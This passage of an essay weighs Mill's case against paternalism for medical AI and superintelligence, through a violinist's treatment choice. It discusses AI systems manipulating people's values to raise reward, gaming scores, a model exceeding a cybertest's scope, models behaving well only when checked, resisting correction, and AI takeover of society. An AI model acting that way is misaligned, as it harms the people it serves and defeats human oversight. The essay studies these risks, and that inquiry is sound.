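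Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's emails or messages reveal what she would want, her doctors can read them and don't need a model. If the messages don't reveal this, the model can only rely on what people in general want, and will make the result sound personal. This is a little oversimplified, because many weak clues can add up to good evidence even when no single message states a wish, and few doctors have time to read ten years of emails. But a family reading the model's answer might be unable to tell whether it came from the patient's own words or from what people like her tend to want.

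In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their three models, none of them built on a language model, were right up to 70.6% of the time. All three, including one that used only demographic data, predicted better than the participants' own partners. How impressive the 70.6% is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, always predicting yes would have been right 65% of the time.

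As of their 2026 article, Earp and colleagues had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no hospital had adopted any such predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor, but a recurring theme in the interviews was that surrogates should still determine how the decision gets made.

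In all these tests, researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction is right, so they ask conscious people about situations they have only imagined. Asking a patient after she recovers may not help, because the illness may have changed what she wants. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that nobody predicted.

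A predictor that is right 71% of the time may still be worth using for an unconscious patient. Someone has to decide for her, and a machine that guesses her choice better than her husband does would not override any decision of hers, so *C* is close to zero in the formula for an override. The prediction is justified only because it stands in for a choice she can no longer make.

The violinist has chosen the milder treatment, so a preference predictor that forecast surgery would be wrong. If she fell into a coma the next day, her choice would be better evidence of her wishes than any forecast, and under substituted judgment her doctors would follow it. The better a machine becomes at predicting preferences, the more reliably its predictions will match her choice. A case for overruling her would have to rest on something else, such as how she will feel later or what is really good for her,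 and a good record of predicting what unconscious patients would choose is not evidence that a machine can judge those things.

### Predictions that change the person

All these tests treat the person as unchanging. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, studies machines whose actions can change what people want. In the usual mathematical model, a machine moves through a series of situations and is rewarded for how well it satisfies a person's preferences, which stay fixed. If its actions can change those preferences, the machine can get more reward either by giving the person more of what she wants or by getting her to want what it can give.

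Suppose a medical system is scored on how highly the violinist values her life after treatment. On the earlier figures, surgery scores 0.63 by her present values and the milder treatment scores 0.75. But surgery would score 0.81 if months of friendly conversation made her care less about losing the violin. The system would therefore have a reason to start those conversations, and it might never need to tell her anything false. Its forecast that she would be glad of the surgery would also come true, partly because the system had changed what she valued.

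Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining such a machine's goal. A machine that serves a person's initial preferences may work against changes she would have welcomed, while one that serves her final preferences has an incentive to manipulate her. A stricter rule lets the machine act only when all the preferences she might come to have would favour the action, which could leave it able to do very little. They concluded that each of the eight definitions either allows influence people would not want or is too cautious. Shortening the machine's planning period helps somewhat, since a system that plans only a few minutes ahead has no incentive to change someone over several months.

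A machine's predictions can influence people even when no influence is intended. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 people based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Each participant could take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told each participant that an AI had already predicted her choice, and that box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted she would take only box B. Her choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes would always earn her $1 more than taking only box B.

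In the larger of two experiments with this design, between 42% and 45% of people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when they thought a random process had filled the box. Across both experiments, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high when people thought an AI had made the prediction. No AI had predicted anything, and participants had heard nothing about the supposed AI's accuracy.

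Giving up the dollar may be reasonable. If someone takes her own choice as evidence of what an accurate predictor foresaw, she has a reason to leave box A alone, though philosophers still disagree about whether it is a good one. The effect also occurred with human predictors. In imagined situations such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed this pattern when a human expert had supposedly made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when nobody had.

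In a further experiment, people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each. For one group, the researchers had the AI always predict that people would take both boxes. More and more of that group did so, and across the experiment as a whole the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, although its method never changed. Accuracy rose because people adjusted to the predictions, but an observer who saw only the score might have concluded that the AI was learning about them. A superintelligence that announced its forecasts for years could build part of its record in the same way.

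Vladimir Nesov argued that a proof of what the violinist will do would control her only if she habitually obeyed proofs about herself. The experiment shows that many people reason differently about a choice once they believe a machine has predicted it. It doesn't show that people obey predictions, since the participants chose before learning what the AI had predicted.

Some people go further and ask a machine to decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates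 were higher in conversations about relationships and how to live.

Some users asked the chatbot for permission to make ordinary decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they saw single conversations and seldom learned what happened next. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may partly reflect a change in who submitted ratings.

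Users gave these conversations higher approval ratings than average. This could mean that many people want to hand over some of their decisions, and Mill would not have stopped them from taking a machine's advice. But it is a bad sign for any system that learns what is good for people from how satisfied they say they are. A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to take over people's judgment because they like it at the time, and the ratings would not include the regret some of them felt afterwards.

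### What better models could remove

Learning error should shrink as models improve. In Park and colleagues' study, training a much smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions raised its accuracy to 75.2%, so more could still be learned from the same information. A superintelligence might learn much more from it.

Some of the error that Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible would also disappear, because they mean only that it cannot be reduced using a particular set of records. A system with access to the violinist's letters, her medical history and recordings of her practising would know things that no survey had covered. Better data would help more here than better reasoning. Error that comes from future events would be harder to remove. A superintelligence might foresee an illness from early signs that doctors miss, but it would have more trouble foreseeing that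 a stranger will hear the violinist teach next spring and offer her a job. It might be excellent at estimating how likely such events are, but it still would not know which of them will happen.

Because people answer inconsistently, a machine can predict someone's answers better than she repeats them without knowing her better than she knows herself. Suppose that on any given day she has a 90% chance of answering yes to some question, whatever she said before. Her answers on two days will agree 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A machine that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. Its accuracy is eight points higher than her consistency, but its prediction reflects only that she usually says yes, which she could have said herself.

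If she has not settled one of her ends, there is no fact about it yet for any model to find. A related difficulty arises when she hears the forecast. Suppose she is deciding whether to have surgery and will do the opposite of whatever the system tells her she will choose. Any forecast it announces will then be wrong, however accurate its model of her is. It could keep the forecast to itself, but then it could not use it to warn her.

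The opposite case is probably more common and more troubling. If the system tells the violinist that she will be happy after surgery, she may go into it hopefully, start teaching early and end up happy. If it tells her that she will always regret it, she may grieve for years. Either forecast would be accurate once she had heard it, so the system could not choose between them on accuracy alone, and its choice would help decide how her life goes.

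More computing power would not supply a measure of what is good for the violinist either. Researchers need the right answers to train or test a model. They can get these for survey questions, choices and, if they wait long enough, satisfaction. To judge what is good for someone, they have so far relied on what that person says, as Zhao and colleagues did. Even if a superintelligence could predict everything the violinist will ever say about her life, it would still need an argument for treating what she says after surgery as better evidence of what is good for her than what she says now.

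## Whether a superintelligence would care, and whether people could tell: the dispute up to December 2026

A system could predict everything the violinist will ever say about her life and still not care how her life goes. Mill's care premise, that each person is the one most interested in her own well-being, would then count against letting the system decide for her, however much it knew. Mill thought majorities often lacked this care, since they judged other people's private conduct without trying to find out what was good for those people.

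But Mill was describing human beings, whose concern for strangers is limited and hard to increase. Nobody could have made a Victorian official care about a particular gambler as much as the gambler cared about himself. The makers of a superintelligence might be able to give it something like that level of concern, and then the care premise could fail along with the knowledge premise.

### Motives that designers choose

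In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence. He wrote that the designers of a superintelligence would specify its original motives, which need not resemble human ones. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity, or one particular human, with no wish to rebel. He thought it just as possible to build one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as it could, and that would resist any attempt to change that goal.

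A machine built to serve the violinist would be a counterexample to the care premise. She cares about her own good, but she also cares about her students and her sister, and sometimes skips a check-up out of laziness. The machine would have no competing aims and would never tire of looking after her. Mill allowed that a devoted relative might care about a person's good as much as that person does, but he did not imagine that an official would.

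The machine would still have no stake in the result, since only she would lose her ability to play if the surgery went badly. In human beings, motive and stake usually go together, so Mill had no need to separate them. A person who neglects her own good suffers for it and often changes her ways. A machine whose goal differed slightly from her good would not be under that pressure to change, and it might resist correction as strongly as Bostrom's paperclip maker.

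Bostrom also suggested that a superintelligence could surpass humans at ethics, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking well. It might understand better than any philosopher why forcing surgery on the violinist would be wrong. That understanding would not make it care, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could follow the same argument and keep the same goal.

A lack of care can also do more damage than a lack of knowledge. Let *q* be the chance that a system aims at the violinist's good. Suppose that if she lets it decide, she gains *S* if it has that aim and loses *L* if it has some other aim. Her expected gain is *qS* − (1 − *q*)*L*, which is positive only when *q* is greater than *L*/(*S* + *L*). If *L* equals *S*, she needs to be more than 50% confident in the system. If *L* is twenty times *S*, she needs to be more than 95% confident. *L* could be very large because a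 system with the wrong aim would push every patient in the same direction, whereas a well-meaning doctor's mistakes partly cancel out across his patients.

### Evidence from present systems

Bostrom's remark about designers assumes that they can give a machine the motives they choose. AI companies shape a model's motives through training rather than writing them in directly. In much of this training, a grader, which may be another model, scores the model's behaviour, and high scores make that behaviour more likely. The model might come to care about what the score is supposed to measure, or about the score itself.

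A superintelligence that cared about its score would fail in the way Mill expected officials to fail, since they could be well informed and still have too little interest in the result. Suppose a medical system is scored on years of survival. If it had learned to aim for a high score, it would push the violinist towards surgery, however well it understood what playing means to her.

A model can also carry out its assigned task in ways that harm people who have no part in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, and it ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope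 of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. A hacking exercise is weak evidence of how a model would treat a patient, but it does bear on whether a model would stop at the limits people had set for it, which a patient would want to know.

Developers try to estimate how likely such failures are to become catastrophic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment (motives that conflict with the developer's intentions) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. The argument relies partly on experience with earlier models. Among other limitations, the company notes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

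METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all their conclusions.

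The specialists were reassured mainly by the limited capabilities of present models, and a superintelligence would by assumption not have those limits. Even with access to a confidential report, they could not confidently rule out bad motives, though the review does not show that present models are indifferent to people. A patient would have much less evidence than the specialists had.

### How a novice can recognise an expert

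The American philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the human version of this difficulty in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who must choose between two supposed experts but can't judge their claims himself. The novice can listen to how each argues, find out whether other experts agree, and look at each one's credentials, track record, and any signs of bias.

Goldman put particular hope in experts' track records. A novice cannot assess an astronomer's calculation that there will be an eclipse on a certain day years from now, but when the day comes he can see whether it happens. Anybody can then judge a claim that only experts could judge before, and a long run of correct predictions gives the novice good reason to trust the astronomer's other calculations.

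As with the eclipse, the violinist can check much of what a superintelligence would tell her, by comparing its earlier forecasts of survival and contentment with what happened to the patients. But no observation would show her whether life without the violin is worth five-sixths of life with it.

Goldman's other kinds of evidence are less useful for judging a superintelligence than for choosing between human experts. He thought a novice could sometimes learn something from watching one expert answer every objection while the other struggles, but a superintelligence could out-argue any human whether it was right or wrong. Goldman also pointed out that agreement among experts counts for little if they would all hold the same opinion whether or not it was true, like the followers of a guru. A thousand copies of one model would agree for a similar reason, and even models from rival companies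 may share training methods and data. The closest thing to an examining board that could give an AI credentials is a reviewer such as METR, but for its October review METR had only the company's own report to examine.

Looking for bias is even harder. A novice can ask who pays a human expert. The violinist can also ask who pays the company that runs her medical system, but she is trying to discover the motives of the system itself.

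A person may learn little from even a perfect record about whether a superintelligence cares about her good. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the system cares and that it only acts as if it did when people can check. Suppose also that an uncaring system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a bad recommendation in each case she can check. After a thousand checked recommendations, all of them good, the chance that hers cares has risen from 50% to about 73%. If an uncaring system would never give a bad recommendation when people could check, the chance stays at 50% however long the record grows, so it matters whether models can recognise tests.

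A patient trusts her husband and her surgeon although she cannot see into their minds. Researchers can study an AI model in ways they cannot study a person, by copying it, testing it in thousands of invented situations and examining the computations inside it. If those methods became reliable, people might know more about a machine's motives than they have ever known about each other's. For now, the patient has better grounds for trusting the surgeon than the machine, because he is human, has motives of a familiar kind and could lose his licence.

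### What companies tell their models about paternalism

AI companies already give their models written rules about how far to defer to users. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the character and conduct it wants training to produce. The constitution asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, and to care about their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

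OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, is closer to a procedure. Under the 2025 text, if a conversation seems to be heading against the user's own long-term goals, the model should briefly tell her so and, once she understands the concern, respect her decision. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, much as Mill excluded children from the principle of liberty.

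Either company's model, if it followed these rules, would tell the violinist about the forecast and then help her arrange the milder treatment. The models might differ if that treatment gave her only a 5% chance of surviving ten years. OpenAI's rule about long-term goals is close to Mill's rule for the man at the bridge, under which a warning is enough once he has understood it. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude would weigh her choice against the danger, and a great enough danger can outweigh her choice, as Arneson thought it should. But Claude would be deciding only whether to help her, not whether anyone may operate on her against her will.

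That difference depends on her being able to get help elsewhere. She can telephone the hospital if one chatbot declines to help. But if the same system ran every hospital and refused to provide the milder treatment, she could only choose surgery or nothing, and its rule about when to decline a request would give it the power to override her.

The rules also state what the companies want, and training may not produce it. Anthropic acknowledges this in the constitution and asks Claude, for now, to give a very high priority to not undermining human oversight, generally above its other values, because training might have given it bad values without anyone noticing. The reasoning for a separate off switch is similar: it has to work even when the machine is wrong about what is good for people.

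The people who live with the rules don't have much control over them either. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely points out that Anthropic once gathered about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but that companies decide whether and how to use such advice. Lovely also reports that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that representative governments might contribute to the document, though he considered legislation too slow at present.

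### Handing over a society

The violinist cannot refuse a government for herself alone, as she can an operation. Giving AI control of a society therefore needs a different justification from overriding one person, even if both start from the claim that the AI would know best. In autumn 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about whether such a handover was coming and whether anyone should want it.

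In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander defended letting a superintelligence decide humanity's direction. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, found the idea alarmingly common there. Her *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes the version she thinks Alexander favours, in which people who had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned would ask it to choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and to arrange things as it saw fit.

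Alexander's proposal depends on the AI both knowing and caring best, and on people having confirmed that it does. It also has to get from the AI being right to the AI being in charge, an inference Estlund called a fallacy. Alexander can reply that people would choose to hand over control. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come in, and finds it unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI is benevolent. A reliable way to check its benevolence would remove that doubt but leave her question about consent unanswered.

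Other people expect a handover without defending it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called this attitude "the silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture that he adapted as an essay. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

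Ball rejects the consensus because he wants humans to keep their primacy, and that reason would hold however much an AI knew or cared. He also doubts the prediction, since people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now than there is. But he concedes that he may be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI begin to outcompete human ones, many of the foundations of liberalism may have to go. The AI companies' success would not show that they served anyone's interests better, though, since a company can win contracts without being good for the people it affects.

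The argument that most resembles the case against Mill reportedly comes from inside Anthropic. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees there believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. By her account, they reason that once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters or keep people from harming themselves better than any person can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

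This argument depends on knowledge, or at least on performance. Self-driving cars suit it unusually well because nearly everybody in a car wants to arrive alive and anyone can count the crashes. A bad driver also endangers other people, so Mill could have restricted her driving without paternalism. Preventing people from harming themselves, by contrast, requires somebody to decide what counts as harm. If harm is measured by the chance of survival, the violinist harms herself by choosing the milder treatment.

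Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei said that when lives are at stake, people should want AI to make the decisions, though society would need time to adapt. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The violinist's choice could fall under either remark. Her life is at stake, but a person might also want to make this kind of decision for herself even if she makes it badly, and Raz reserves such decisions for her.

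Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei would not trade legitimacy or self-determination for greater efficiency or security. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared AI government to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently.

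People disagree about how much weight to give this denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements over the years. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Whatever Amodei privately expects, his stated argument is about legitimacy, so it does not depend on people knowing their own interests better, or caring about them more, than an AI would.

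His distinction between governing and completing a task also works fairly well for one person. An AI that performs the violinist's whole operation with her consent is completing a task, while one that decides whether she has the operation is governing her, though only in that matter. The distinction is harder to apply to a society that hands over a great many tasks one at a time, because people could keep the right to decide but no longer understand what they were deciding. Castro reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science without any AI formally taking power.

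In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment and that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

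The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so the proposal is partly a response to the checking problem. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei had already complained, in the reply that Mills reports, that rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. All these executives sell competing products, which is a reason to judge their arguments separately from their sincerity.

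Their critics think that legitimacy requires more than any of them offers. Lovely argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology, and that nobody has put this to a vote. Mowshowitz doubts that people could keep control of a superintelligence once it existed. He writes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that every alternative to handover he knows of, apart from not building superintelligence, is at least as bad or would soon collapse. If he is right, agreeing that people ought to remain in charge would not keep them in charge.

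### The benevolent master

A governing AI might interfere with people less than a human majority does. It would have no distaste for pork or for the way other people worship, and if its designers gave it Mill's principle of liberty, it might apply the principle more faithfully than any parliament has. Such an AI would interfere less with the violinist, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow would say that she was still not free.

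Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, who revived a republican tradition. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Its power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to take account of the other party's interests as that party judges them. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets, and Sparrow answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets.

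This objection does not depend on either of Mill's premises. It would apply even to a superintelligence that knew the violinist perfectly, cared only about her and never overruled her.

A defender of friendly AI can reply that the AI's power would not be arbitrary if it interfered only to serve people's interests. Sparrow answers that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, put a stop to it. Citizens can overthrow a government, but the writers who worry about superintelligence assume that people could not overthrow a superintelligence. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would not satisfy him either, because it would listen to them only as long as it wished to.

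The defender can go further and suppose that the designers have fixed the AI's motives so that it never wants to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. But he holds that people would still be at the machine's mercy, since it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the machine could never want to, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also be risky, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own and nobody could then correct it.

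Sparrow seems to reach this conclusion too quickly. Saying that a machine could harm people if it wanted to means little if nothing could ever make it want to. A surgeon could kill the violinist while she is under anaesthetic, but nobody would say that he dominates her. Sparrow can reply that the surgeon has to answer to courts and colleagues, whereas a superintelligence would answer to nobody. This is a good reply as long as people are unsure of the machine's motives, because courts and colleagues matter most when someone's motives turn out to be bad. If people could be certain that its goodwill was permanent, they would have less to fear from its power, and the remaining objection would mainly be the indignity of living by its permission. Many people would mind that a great deal, though perhaps not enough to give up a cure for most cancers.

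Domination also counts differently from the harms of an override. In the formula (2*p* − 1)*S* − *C*, the violinist suffers the harm *C* each time somebody overrules her. If Sparrow is right, people lose their freedom once, on the day of the handover, even if the AI never overrules anyone. If that loss is *D* and the AI then makes *n* decisions that each gain people *S*, the handover is worth *nS* − *D*, and with enough decisions the gains will exceed any fixed loss. A republican would have to say that many small benefits cannot outweigh freedom, much as Riley's Mill says about the security of rights.

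People might also vote to hand control to a superintelligence, which would make it hard to call the superintelligence an intruder. Mill's remarks about a man who sells himself into slavery apply to such a vote. A society that handed over control for good would likewise give up the later choices that could have shown whether the arrangement was bearable. It would also give up the choices of everyone who had voted against the handover and everyone born after it.
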